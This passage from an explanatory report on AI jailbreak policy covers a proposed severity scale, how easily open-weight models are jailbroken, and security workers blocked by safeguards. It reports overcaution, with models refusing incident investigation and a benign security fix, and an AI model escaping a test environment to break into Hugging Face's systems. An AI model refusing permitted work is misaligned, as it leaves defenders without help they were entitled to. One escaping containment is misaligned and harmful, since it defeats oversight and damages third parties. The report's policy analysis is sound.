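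Anthropic later made Fable 5 available again worldwide. It also proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, partly so that developers and governments could discuss them in the same terms. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and considers four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
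- how easily other people could find it

If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, its rating is 0 whatever its other scores are. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021 and is a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but it would now rate 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

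The scale comes from a company with an interest in how governments judge jailbreaks of its models, but some way of grading jailbreaks seems necessary. A rule that allowed no jailbreaks would have excluded every system AISI had tested by December 2025. It would also treat a single answer about an old flaw the same as a reusable method for attacking hospitals. Deciding who assigns the scores is harder, since a developer and a government could interpret "existing tools" differently.

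### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the copy keeps its trained refusals but runs without the developer's guardrails. AISI notes that basic techniques can remove these refusals cheaply. The developer can't patch a copy once someone has downloaded it.

Attackers often don't need to modify the weights. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also do worst on Gray Swan's tracker when they act as autonomous agents.

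Filtering the training data can also protect a model that people download. In October 2026, AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone later fine-tunes the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models held up better against fine-tuning, so durability may depend on the kind of model and on how much data an attacker has.

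Open-weight models limit how long a guardrail on a proprietary model can keep an ability out of reach. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of proprietary models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), both OpenAI models successfully attacked a realistic company network with their cyber safeguards off. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities between about March and June 2027. Good guardrails would then have given defenders a few months to find and fix weaknesses, and AISI considers that temporary delay worthwhile.

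### Security workers who can't get help

Defenders need the same models to find those weaknesses, and guardrails sometimes stop them. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group Talos, describes analysts who ask a model to explain an exploit or untangle malicious code and get a refusal. They then have to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack.

Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to investigate using its usual commercial model, but the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't make that switch quickly, and recommends that security teams track refusals and keep another model ready.

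The same problem can affect smaller jobs. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. Under Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5, fixing a simple or already identified flaw is a benign use that the classifiers aren't meant to block. Anthropic expects some mistakes of this kind because it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request must look clearly safe to get through.

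The engineer could have applied for an exemption but objected to waiting several business days, giving up special terms on data retention and handing over an identity document, with no guarantee of approval. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, confirmed the flaw and helped fix it. This case shows that identity checks, the obvious defense against false claims of permission, can deter an honest user with a small job.

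Bianco and the engineer both argue that guardrails slow down defenders while criminals use models without them. This argument is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well, since blocking them mostly inconveniences honest users, and weaker for abilities that only the newest proprietary models have, because criminals can't yet get those elsewhere. Anthropic partly follows this distinction in its rules. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and treats finding easier flaws as low-risk, although its safety margin still blocks a large fraction of requests to find the easier ones.

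Safeguards make similar mistakes with biologists. Constantin reports that they also blocked the CDC, the US public health agency, even though Cisco's researchers could get past them. After the improvement in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 still answered only 56.7% of BioTIER's harmless and borderline questions. Grok 4.7 answered at least 97% of them but refused fewer of the hazardous questions.

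A developer can also delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that, as of July 2026, one leading laboratory had recently delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards.
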